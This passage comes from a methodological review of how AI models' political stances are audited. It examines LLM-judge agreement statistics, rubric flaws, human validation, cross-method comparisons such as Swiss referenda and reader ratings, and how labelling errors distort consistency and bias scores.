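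That distinction affected which answers counted, even though it has no bearing on an answer's stance. Timoneda's rule removed 28% of Gemma's climate answers and none of Claude's. Based on each judge's own refusal rate, only about a quarter of the removed Gemma answers were possible refusals. The rest would have stayed in if Timoneda had merged the two other labels before comparing the judges. The removals did little harm in this case. Gemma's answers shifted towards the user by 0.20 points per step of the user's views under the joint rule, and by 0.17 or 0.24 under one judge alone.

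### Why 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.25

The Nazism result looks contradictory, but it has the same cause as the negative alpha in the lopsided rent example. The published figures imply that the judges would nearly always have agreed by luck:

chance agreement = (0.980 − 0.249) ÷ (1 − 0.249) = 0.973

Nearly every answer about Nazism takes a position. If two judges each gave almost 99% of the answers the label "takes a position" at random, without reading them, they would agree on about 97% and disagree on roughly 71 of the 2,661. The real judges disagreed on about 53, roughly a quarter fewer than chance would produce, which gives a kappa of 0.249.

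Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues call this a paradox and recommend another measure, AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. AC1 was 0.88 for the clinical trials and would be about 0.98 for the Nazism answers.

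But AC1 can be high even when evaluators can't reliably identify rare categories. One of the three evaluators found no community trials, a rare category, while the others found four and six. On another question, about trial design, Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common types. Kappa, at 0.23, reflected this problem better than AC1, at 0.78.

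The low kappa on Nazism doesn't undermine Timoneda's finding that the assistants don't refuse to condemn Nazism, because that finding only requires the judges to get the common label right. But the judges agreed on a refusal only twice, so we can't tell from the data whether they would recognise refusals if there were more of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa and alpha because of this problem, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises calculating kappa separately for each category. With only two agreed refusals, a separate kappa would be very uncertain, so the plain count is more informative.

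### "Yes" to a question the judge never saw

The one-word replies described in the first section were a more serious problem for the stance scores on Nazism. When the user pressed a second time, asking for a straight answer without caveats, 85% of the replies were five words or fewer. When the judges split between 5 and 0 on a bare "Yes", the 5 meant studied neutrality and the 0 meant defending Nazism.

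This created two false findings. After the second press, Gemma's average fell to 5.26 and Grok's to 7.30, as if they had softened their condemnation of Nazism. Gemma also appeared to condemn Nazism about one point less strongly with the neutral user than with the sympathetic one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Timoneda's correction gave a 10 to short replies that began with an affirmation and a 0 to those that began with "No". Both models' averages rose to 10.00, and the difference between the users disappeared.

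The error affected some assistants much more than others. Timoneda's rule changed 99 of Gemma's scores and 75 of Grok's but none of GPT-5.5's, even though all of GPT-5.5's replies to the second press were also short. GPT-5.5 presumably gave replies such as "Yes, it was evil", which make sense on their own. Without the correction, the audit's ranking of the assistants' moral firmness would have depended partly on whether they repeated a word from the question.

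The same kind of reply caused little trouble on the pizza topic, where the judges mostly read "Yes" as support for pineapple. This is perhaps because the first line of the pizza rubric describes the text as an answer about "whether pineapple belongs on pizza". The Nazism rubric in effect describes the text only as an answer about Nazism, without including the question of whether Nazism was evil.

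Timoneda wrote the correction after seeing the scores. That is normally a reason for suspicion in a preregistered study, but the original scores were plainly wrong, and Timoneda reports both versions. Giving the judges the question would have been simpler. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of models that process images as well as text, used a similar pair of judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and gave both the prompt and image along with each of the 21,708 answers.

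Judges who are shown the user's statement also need clear instructions on how to use it. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the judges score how assistants replied while the user was still describing their views on abortion, and this time showed them the user's statement. Under the first version of the rubric, pushing back on the user counted as leaning away from the user's side. One reply argued for exceptions to a user who wanted a ban without any. One judge gave it a 6 because it disagreed with an opponent of abortion, and the other gave it a 3 because a ban with exceptions is still restrictive. The judges' scores in this 40-call pilot correlated at −0.17. Timoneda discarded them and told the judges to score the position a reply ends up defending. The correlation on a test set of 30 replies was then 0.73.

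### Gun control and an explanation that falls short

Timoneda also attributes the poor agreement on gun control to one-word replies. The user asked whether people should have "free access to guns", and the scale runs from 0 for unrestricted access to 10 for near-total restriction. GPT-5.5 always scored a bare "Yes" as 0 and almost always scored a bare "No" as 6, while Claude scored both as 5. Averaging the judges' scores puts "Yes" at 2.5 and "No" at 5.5, only 3 points apart even though the answers are opposites.

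The published counts show that one-word replies can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The judges differed by five points on the 28 bare "Yes" replies and usually by one point on the 414 bare "No" replies, but they were at least three points apart on 507 answers, so most of those must be longer answers. Excluding the one-word replies slightly raises the average gap, from 1.44 points to about 1.5. On GPT-5.5's own answers, which included no bare "Yes", the judges' scores correlated at −0.38.

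Timoneda doesn't analyse the longer answers, so the cause is unknown, though the rubric may be part of it. The rubric assigns a 5 to an assistant that rejects "free access" while defending gun ownership with background checks, but a judge could easily focus on the rejection and score it higher. Rescoring the one-word replies doesn't fix most of the problem, so the gun-control averages deserve much less trust than those for the other topics.

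### Does a joke about pizza express a view?

Timoneda's test for a refusal is whether the assistant presents a view as its own. This is workable for abortion, where assistants often say outright that they have no personal opinion, but it works badly for pizza. If an assistant replies that the only wrong pizza is an empty box, one judge could read this as endorsing all toppings and another as dodging the question. The instructions don't settle which reading is right, because the pizza rubric gives a 5 to answers that call the question a matter of taste, while the classifier can label the same answers "refuses", which leaves them without a score.

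Measured refusal rates depended heavily on whether the two judges were used together or GPT-5.5 was used alone. When the user had revealed no preference, DeepSeek refused the pizza question 90% of the time according to the two judges together, but 18% according to GPT-5.5 alone. For Gemma, the figures were 97% and 60%.

The 90% refusal rate counts only the answers on which the judges agreed. The published shares imply that they agreed on just ten of DeepSeek's 50 answers, nine refusals and one that took a position. Requiring agreement therefore discarded the other 40 and left a sample made up almost entirely of refusals. Timoneda notes that the judges often disagree on these answers and bases no claim on them.

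On abortion, the refusal rates measured by the two judges were much closer, though GPT-5.5 found somewhat fewer refusals for most systems. It classified 87% of Claude's answers as refusals, compared with 92% when Claude was the judge. The share of Claude's answers counted as taking a position was therefore 13% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 8% with Claude as judge.

### The human check

The answers used for the human check came from an earlier pilot on abortion, run on an older GPT model, according to the paper's appendix. The main text describes the check as a subsample of 700 classifications, which reads like a sample from the audit. Timoneda scored the pilot answers by hand in two passes, then dropped 33 of them before the comparison. These included 15 on which the two passes differed by at least two points and four marked as doubtful, so the comparison left out some of the hardest cases.

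The judges scored only 145 of the remaining 700. They called 527 refusals and disagreed about the label of 28. On the 145 answers, the average of the two judges' scores compared with Timoneda's as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.74 |
| Within one point | 78% |
| Same score | 28% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Average difference (judges minus Timoneda) | −0.54 |

The judges' scores were lower because the rubric puts "legal with limits" lower on the scale than Timoneda did. A shift of about half a point could move an average near the middle to the other side. GPT-5.5's answers to strongly conservative users averaged 4.82 in the audit, which is slightly restrictive, and adding 0.54 would raise that to 5.36, which is slightly permissive.

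Nobody knows whether that correction would be right, because the pilot model never argued for restricting abortion. The check therefore covers only the upper half of the scale, and this narrow range may also have lowered the correlation. Some of the audit's most striking results are in the lower half, such as DeepSeek's answers to strongly conservative users, which averaged about 0.1. An answer that calls for a total ban is hard to misread, so the extreme scores are probably sound, but the check provides no evidence about scores of 2, 3 or 4.

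The check also has only one coder, Timoneda, who designed the study and wrote the rubric. Timoneda's second pass tests the stability of the coding, but no second person tested its reproducibility. Because the check covers only one system and one topic, it can't show whether the judges make more mistakes with some assistants than with others, or whether they read gun-control answers correctly. Timoneda acknowledges that it doesn't replace hand coding of the audit's own answers.

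Of the 555 answers that the judges left out, Timoneda had given 347 a 5, the neutral point, and 208 a 6 or a 7, a slight lean towards legal abortion. Timoneda concludes that the exclusions fall where the human coder put the neutral point, but more than a third of them do not. Those answers are much like the made-up rent answer, which disclaims an opinion and then favours one side.

### Results under each judge alone

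Timoneda also recalculated the results using one judge at a time, with no answers excluded. The main abortion results hold up well. This table shows how many points an assistant's stance moved towards the user for each step from strongly conservative to strongly liberal:

| System | Both judges | GPT-5.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
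| Grok | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Gemma isn't in the table because it refused every time. GPT-5.5 found more accommodation than Claude did in every system, including itself, so there is no sign of bias in its own favor. Under both judges, Claude also takes positions more often with strongly conservative users than with others.

Three results did not hold up. GPT-5.5's gun-control answers appeared to move very slightly against the user's side, but this effect disappeared with Claude as the only judge. Claude's apparent accommodation on Catalan independence was based on ten answers and was no longer significant. Most importantly, Grok's gun-control answers had seemed to follow the user's views on abortion. The slope was 0.27 with both judges and 0.43 with GPT-5.5 alone, but 0.11 with Claude alone, which is compatible with no effect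 (p = 0.21).

Timoneda writes in a footnote that the paper doesn't treat these three results as findings. That is true of the first two. But Timoneda also states in the abstract that accommodation can spill over to topics not yet discussed, and the audit's only example of this is the third result, Grok's gun-control answers.

The Grok result has better evidence behind it than the disputed scores. Timoneda counted how often Grok replied with a bare "Yes" to free access to guns, and found it in 16 of 46 answers to strongly conservative users, 6 of 94 to moderately conservative ones, and none of 119 to liberals. The count doesn't use a 0-to-10 scale, and it's hard to see how a judge's error could produce that pattern. The count supports a narrower claim than the abstract's, since the effect is concentrated in one group of users and appears mostly when they press for a straight answer. The user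 had also just asked Grok to guess their politics, which may have made Grok more likely to take their politics into account.

GPT-5.5 alone scored an additional set of conversations about vaccine safety and a comparison of Grok 4.3 with the older Grok 3. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, Grok 4.3's abortion answers to strongly conservative users averaged 0.83, compared with 0.07 in the main analysis. For strongly liberal users, the figures were 4.41 and 4.05. Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.24, so a discrepancy of that size is far too small to explain the change between releases. The comparison for strongly conservative users is much weaker, because Grok 3 gave them only two answers that took a position.

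## Whether judged positions match other measures of the same models

Even if a judge labels every answer in an audit correctly, the audit may not predict well what the model does elsewhere. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to test audits' convergent and predictive validity against questionnaires, votes on real proposals and readers' impressions, and these measures often give different results.

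### A questionnaire and 48 referenda

The clearest mismatch comes from a study that used no automated judge. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested models with two Swiss instruments. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with politicians. Sixty-six models answered on a four-point scale from yes to no, and Barmettler compared their answers to 67 questions with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament.

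The second instrument was a set of 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine models were given the government's short summary of each proposal and asked to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main condition, so the results cover only the other eight models. A script identified each vote by searching for the keyword "yes" or "no", which makes scoring errors very unlikely.

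On Smartvote, the models agreed most with parties on the left and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referenda, five of the eight models instead agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, but agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6. The rank correlation between how far right a party is and how much the models agreed with it averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda.

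Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a specific bill has costs. This is only partly convincing, because one Smartvote question, on a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, is already specific. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against each proposal, while the short referendum summaries didn't.

Some models may have tended to vote no regardless of the proposal. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Suppose a left-wing party recommends voting yes on 30 of the 48 and a centrist party on 20. A model that always votes no agrees with the left-wing party 18 times and with the centrist party 28 times, so it looks centrist whatever the proposals are about.

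Remembering the results of past referenda could have a similar effect. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 referenda. Barmettler argues that remembering the outcomes wouldn't explain the shift, because an outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But centrist parties are usually on the winning side of Swiss referenda, so a model that repeated the outcomes would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the public on votes held after a model's release, but the two models with reported figures had only eight such votes each.

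Barmettler also concludes that a model's place on the questionnaire doesn't predict how it votes, based on a correlation of −0.25. With eight models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.6. There was also little variation to predict from, since the models were less spread out along Smartvote's main left–right axis than the politicians within four of the six parties. The shift in the average is much better supported, since all eight models moved in the same direction.

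### The same judges with different requests

Chalkidis held the scoring fixed and changed the requests. Three judges, from DeepSeek, Mistral and NVIDIA, scored each answer from −2 to +2, and the majority decided. Half of the requests came from templates, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest in the style of real users. These are GPT-5.4 mini's average scores on two topics when the request was meant to be neutral:

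| Type of request | Climate, template | Climate, natural | Ukraine, template | Ukraine, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −1.63 | −0.39 | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 | +1.16 | +0.26 |
| Writing | −1.56 | −0.06 | +1.36 | +0.02 |

Negative scores on climate mean the answer treats the problem as urgent, and positive scores on Ukraine mean it favours Ukraine. An evaluator who used only templates would report strong positions on both topics, while one who used natural requests would find the same model nearly neutral.

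The difference seems to come from the phrases that fill the templates. Each phrase has to fit dozens of different sentences, and a phrase that fits them all, such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", may already suggest a side. When two annotators guessed which stance each request was meant to convey, their guesses also matched the intended stance less closely for templates (average kappa 0.69) than for natural requests (0.97).

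Climate and Ukraine account for 85% of the total gap between the two kinds of neutral request, and the results were mostly close on the other four topics.

The judges may have contributed to the gap. Nobody checked their labels against human ones, and they agreed with each other less on answers to natural requests (an alpha of 0.82) than on answers to templates (0.91). The answers to natural requests also tended to be more hedged. If the judges default to "neutral" when an answer is hedged, as GPT-4o did with indirect tweets, they made these answers look more neutral than they were.

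### Two audits of open answers

For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write 148,302 texts in Swedish before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 templates from *IssueBench* for essays, speeches, social media posts and other writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each request and text and assigned one of *IssueBench*'s six labels. Two people were due to label a sample of 540 texts as a check, but they hadn't finished when the paper came out.

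The templates are a problem here too. The paper's example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which asks for only one side. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals when the request was supposedly neutral. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although Bruinsma and colleagues treat the two proposals as pointing in opposite directions. The scores therefore seem to largely measure how readily a model argues for whatever the request mentions. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading them as left–right ideology.

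Comparisons between models are safer, because every model received the same requests. Grok 4.3 scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the act, which put it to the right of the other models on both issues.

Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the results as evidence of centrism, which they support only weakly. Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote neutral text on every proposal would be 1 point from a party that mildly agreed or disagreed and 2 points from one that strongly agreed or disagreed. It would therefore be closest to the party with the largest number of mild answers, even if that party was on the far left. GPT's average distance from each of the eight parties ranged only from 1.52 to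 1.78, and no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model.

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) report the results. The Decoder says the Post published its code, but neither article says whether a person or a model sorted the answers. The percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, in which case one answer would change a percentage by about three points.

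Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, and Grok 4.3 did so in 40%. Grok also gave only right-leaning arguments in 33% of its answers, while Claude never did. Subtracting the right-only share from the left-only share gives a left lean of 43 points for Claude and 7 for Grok, so Grok looks more neutral. But Claude gave both sides in 57% of its answers, compared with 27% for Grok. Which model is less biased depends on whether bias means leaning to one side overall or leaving out one side in individual answers.

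The two audits' results do match for Grok on gender. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights. The audits used different languages, tasks and scoring, so this match is better evidence of a real tendency than either result alone.

### How slanted the answers seem to readers

Readers may not notice a position that a judge detects. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans pairs of answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics, without naming the models, and asked them to compare the slant of the two answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives a total of 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

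*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. One answer that readers saw as left-leaning came from an Alibaba model. It argued that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

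These perceptions match the two audits only in part:

| Company | Slant seen by readers, 2025 | Post, 2026: left only / both / right only | Swedish audit: issues with mostly neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Furthest left | 80% / 17% / 3% | 77 of 107 |
| xAI | Second furthest left | 40% / 27% / 33% | 9 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | 70% left only | 11 of 107 |
| Google | Close to neutral, the least slanted | 7% / 93% / 0% | 43 of 107 |
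| Anthropic | Not reported separately | 43% / 57% / 0% | 31 of 107 |

OpenAI's models are furthest left and Google's are most balanced in both American tests. The two tests give conflicting results for DeepSeek and xAI, but the models changed between tests. That may well explain the conflict for xAI, since Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users far less permissive answers on abortion than Grok 3 did.

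Perceived slant also depends on things outside the text. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with ChatGPT, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party. Telling people it was biased against them raised this perception in both groups, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant. Westwood and colleagues limited the effect of such prior beliefs by hiding the models' names.

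Readers also don't always recognise the position a researcher intended. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots that were supposed to agree or disagree with them while representing one of the two parties. Overall, 73% of participants perceived the intended agreement or disagreement, but the share ranged from 54% to 97% depending on the condition. Some of the misses may have occurred because the chatbot failed to take its assigned side, rather than because the participant misread it.

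Evidence is mixed on whether an automated judge can predict what readers will perceive. Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI couldn't yet do this accurately. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) likewise found that language models overestimated how well their edits would make news acceptable to people of the other party. But *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' scores with average human ratings of 250 news segments, and the models' scores accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in the ratings. Television news includes openly partisan segments, which are easy to tell apart. Assistants' answers are often much more alike, so a judge that did well on television news could still miss the slant readers see in them.

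### What could explain a mismatch

GPT's results are the most puzzling in the table. It wrote mostly neutral text in the Swedish audit, yet 80% of its answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. The two tests differed in country and perhaps in model version, which might explain the discrepancy, but there are at least three other possible reasons.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have labelled slanted Swedish texts as neutral. Coders from both political sides could test this by labelling texts from both audits without seeing the original labels. If the gap shrinks with their labels, the scoring caused at least part of it.

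GPT may also behave differently in the two tasks, writing balanced essays but taking a side when asked directly. To test this, an evaluator could give one version of GPT the Post's questions, both as direct questions and as essay requests, and have the same people label all the responses. Any remaining difference between the two tasks would come from GPT's behaviour.

Finally, the two audits may measure different things. An answer that only describes a wealth tax and notes that it would reduce inequality could count as neutral under the Swedish codebook, because it is mainly descriptive, and as containing only left-leaning arguments under the Post's scheme. Both labels would be correct under their own definitions. Scoring one set of answers under both schemes would show how much of the gap comes from those definitions.

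A model can help both sides equally on request and still take a side when the user doesn't. Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but Grok 4.3 often gave only one side in its answers to the Post. Both results could be right even if nothing changed between the versions.

Barmettler's study rules out judge error but can't separate the other two explanations, because the topics, the answer scale and the wording all changed at once. A better test would be to rewrite the 48 referenda as Smartvote-style questions with the same four options and give both versions to the same models.

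The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a more general design from psychology, measures several traits with several methods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies it to personality and also compares the models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour. People rated 300 of the 2,500 answers, and the study used their ratings as the main standard because language model judges may share biases with the models they judge.

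For politics, the traits could be positions on taxes, immigration and abortion, and the methods could be a questionnaire, judged essays and readers' ratings. One method could also work without a judge, as in Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which compares models' language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. If the scores reflect positions, models' questionnaire scores on immigration should correlate more strongly with their essay scores on immigration than with their questionnaire scores on taxes. If all the questionnaire scores rise and fall together whatever the topic, they mostly reflect the method, as Grok's habit of voting no in the referenda did.

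### Whether there is one position to measure

Some mismatches may persist however good the measurement is, because a model's answers may not reflect a single position. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked Grok for 77 texts about a third legal gender, 12 supported it, 37 opposed it, 25 were neutral and 3 were refusals, even though the requests were all supposedly neutral and the temperature was 0. The average position was −0.46, but few individual texts were near it.

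Language can matter as much as the type of text. In the Swiss referenda, Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although the Romansh figure comes from only about 28 answers because Mistral refused many of the questions. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referenda, so not every model varies this much by language.

If a model's behaviour varies by task, its average position depends on which tasks the evaluator includes. On natural requests from users who favoured more open immigration, GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward their view by 0.78 points when they wanted information, 0.92 when they wanted an opinion and 1.82 when they wanted help with writing. The average is therefore 1.82 for writing requests alone, 1.17 for an equal mix, and about 0.95 for a mix with one-tenth writing and the rest split evenly. All three averages are correct,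 and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which mix to use. An evaluator can match the mix to real use, but that mix changes with the users.

Other evidence suggests that models' positions are stable. *MillStone* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Moore and colleagues, which found that large models made consistent value judgments across paraphrases, languages and types of question, sometimes more consistent than people's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, placed 33 models on the political compass. According to Barmettler, differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in their results, and differences in phrasing explained under 2%. This is good evidence of stable differences between models on a questionnaire, but those differences may not carry over to other tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in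 LLMs* (2026), models' descriptions of their own dispositions poorly predicted their choices, even in scenarios written to match the descriptions closely.

People are inconsistent too. A voter may want lower public spending but oppose cuts to every particular programme. It's still useful to say that this voter supports the health service, and it seems similarly reasonable to say that a model tends to favour a policy in a certain kind of task. There is only weak evidence for the much stronger claim that the model sits at one point between left and right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and concluded that one pass through a political questionnaire isn't enough. It also didn't establish a simple link between a model's place on the political compass and harm in later tasks.

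To test how far a score extends, an evaluator could calculate a model's lean from its essays on half of the issues. The evaluator could then use that score to predict the model's essays on the other half, its answers to direct questions, and its votes on real proposals. The score is useful for whichever of these it predicts better than a guess based on the average model.

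## How labelling errors change consistency and bias scores

A judge that mislabels 10% of answers can distort a study's result by much more than 10% or hardly at all, depending on what the study reports and which answers the judge gets wrong. This matters for real audits because judges and people disagreed on more than 10% of answers in several of the validation samples described earlier.

### Flips that the judge creates

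Suppose an assistant takes the same position every time, and a judge with two labels, "for" and "against", has an independent chance e of mislabelling each answer. The labels of two answers differ if the judge gets exactly one of them wrong:

false flips = 2e(1 − e)

If a judge mislabels 10% of answers, it gives different labels to 18% of pairs in which both answers take the same position (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). With five paraphrases of a question, the labels all match only if the judge is right five times (0.9⁵, or 59%) or wrong five times, which almost never happens. At least one label therefore differs on 41% of questions, although the assistant never changed its position.

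| Answers compared | 2% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |

Now suppose the assistant really does change position in 10% of pairs. The judge reports a real flip unless it gets exactly one of the two answers wrong, so it reports 82% of the real flips and invents flips in 18% of the other pairs:

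0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.244

The study reports a flip rate of 24.4%, and two-thirds of those flips are the judge's mistakes.

An evaluator who knows the false flip rate can recover the true flip rate by subtracting the false rate from the reported rate and dividing by one minus twice the false rate. Here that gives (0.244 − 0.18) ÷ 0.64, or 10%. But the result is very sensitive to the judge's error rate. An estimated error rate of 10%, based on 200 hand-coded answers, is compatible with a true error rate of about 7% to 15%, so the corrected flip rate could be between 0% and 16%.

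### Errors that hide flips

Real judges probably create fewer false flips than they would if their mistakes were independent, because they tend to make the same mistake on similar answers. If e is the judge's error rate and r is the correlation between its mistakes on the two answers in a pair, the share of pairs with a false flip is 2e(1 − e)(1 − r). At an error rate of 10%, that is 9% of pairs when r is 0.5 and none when r is 1.

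Repeated labelling mistakes can also hide real changes in position. Suppose an assistant supports rent caps under half of the wordings and opposes them under the other half, but always opens with a long account of the supporters' arguments. A judge that relies on the opening will label every answer "for", and the consistency score will be perfect. The score would also be perfect if an assistant hedged every answer and the judge defaulted to "neither" on hedged answers, even if the assistant's position changed between wordings.

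The usual validation sample consists of separate answers, so it can be used to estimate the error rate but not whether the mistakes come in pairs. Differences in how mistakes pair up may explain why Llama 4 Scout reported far more stance reversals than the other judges of ideological mimicry, although it matched people about equally often. To validate a flip rate, coders need to label both answers in a pair, ideally without knowing that the two belong together.

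### Published consistency scores

*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested whether 12 models hold their positions under argument. Each model responded to 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, first alone, then with a supporting argument and with a counterargument. An inference classifier labelled each free-text reply as agreement or disagreement, with no label for a balanced reply. If the label changed, the stance counted as unstable. For the left-leaning models, 52% of model-topic pairs were unstable.

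With three labels per topic, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time would make a perfectly steady model look unstable on 27% of topics. An error rate of 22% would be enough to produce the whole 52%. A rate that high is plausible, because *Only a Little to the Left* found an off-the-shelf inference classifier too inaccurate to use on models' political answers. The counterarguments could cause further errors, because they negate the original statement and so reverse the meaning of a reply that begins "I agree".

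Kabir and colleagues have evidence that the instability isn't all noise. They sampled 20 answers per statement and measured how much the meaning varied, which separated stable from unstable stances with a score of up to 0.78 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Purely random labelling errors wouldn't produce that score, but hedged answers might if they vary more in meaning and are also harder to classify. The 52% therefore remains hard to interpret.

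Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues such as Kashmir and the Arab Spring. They asked each question in three paraphrases and took the majority stance, then checked whether that stance changed when the prompt included arguments, reversed the question or used another language. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

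Taking a majority reduces the judge's noise. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and false flips between two prompts fall from 18% to about 5%. But a majority also hides variation in the model's own answers, as Alali and colleagues acknowledge. In their published table, at least one of the three direct questions got the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 combinations. When a single answer changes, a move from 3–0 to 2–1 disappears from the later results, while a move from 2–1 to 1–2 counts as a complete reversal.

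Taking the majority of several answers can also create flips. Suppose a model favours one side in 60% of its answers, whatever the prompt. The majority of three answers will favour that side 65% of the time, so two prompts will produce different majorities in 46% of comparisons. A reader would conclude that the model is easy to sway, even though the prompt has no effect on it.

The human check in this study found 58 of 60 labels correct. At that error rate, independent mistakes would make the three labels disagree about 10% of the time for a model whose position never changed, which is half the rate in the table. But a sample of 60 is also consistent with error rates from 1% to 11%, which would produce false disagreements 3% to 29% of the time. The distribution of disagreements across issues is more informative. They occurred for eight of the nine models on Kashmir and for none on seven other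 issues, so they reflect something about particular topics, either real changes in the models' positions or answers that are hard to label.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), the study mentioned earlier that found large models about as consistent as people, did not use the judge for most of its results. It measured consistency in multiple choice from the probability that a model gave to each option. This somewhat favours the models in the comparison with people, because a person who says yes once and no once looks completely inconsistent, while a model that moves from 55% yes to 45% yes has barely changed.

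Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 to judge open answers. Its labels agreed with those of two other models at a median kappa of 0.7, but the researchers warn that all three may miss the same features. Most of the models tested looked somewhat less consistent in open answers than in multiple choice. Random labelling errors would also lower measured consistency, so some of the gap may come from the judge.

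*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) has the best design for measuring a model's own reliability. The researchers sampled 30 answers to every prompt and counted a stance as reliable only if the model clearly leaned one way. The stance also had to stay the same under paraphrasing and reordering of the options, and to reverse when the statement was negated. A simple rule identified the chosen option, and the researchers checked a sample of its results.

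Random labelling errors do little damage to this kind of test. If a model that consistently favours one side gives 30 favourable answers and a judge mislabels three of them, 90% still look favourable, and the model passes. The tests also found weaknesses. Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as people on paraphrases, with a kappa of 0.89 against 0.90, but less consistent on negated statements. A consistent respondent should give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so kappa should be strongly negative. It was −0.36 for the model and −0.69 for people. The models tested are now old, but the method would work equally well on new ones.

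### A gap between two identical models

A bias score usually compares models with each other, so it depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes with each of them. Suppose two assistants, A and B, each favour rent caps in 30% of their answers. The judge correctly labels 90% of these answers "for", whichever assistant wrote them. It also wrongly labels 5% of A's other answers and 15% of B's other answers "for", perhaps because B writes about tenants more warmly.

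A: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

B: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.375

The study reports a seven-point gap between two assistants that have the same position. The judge's pooled validation accuracy of 90% does not reveal this error. With 100 answers per assistant, a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 it is highly statistically significant.

Error rates that are the same for every model do less harm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal error rates pull every score towards one value, which depends on the judge. With B's error rates, that value is 60%, so a true share of 30% appears as 37.5% and one of 90% appears as 82.5%. The most one-sided assistants look more moderate than they are, but the assistants are still ranked in the right order.

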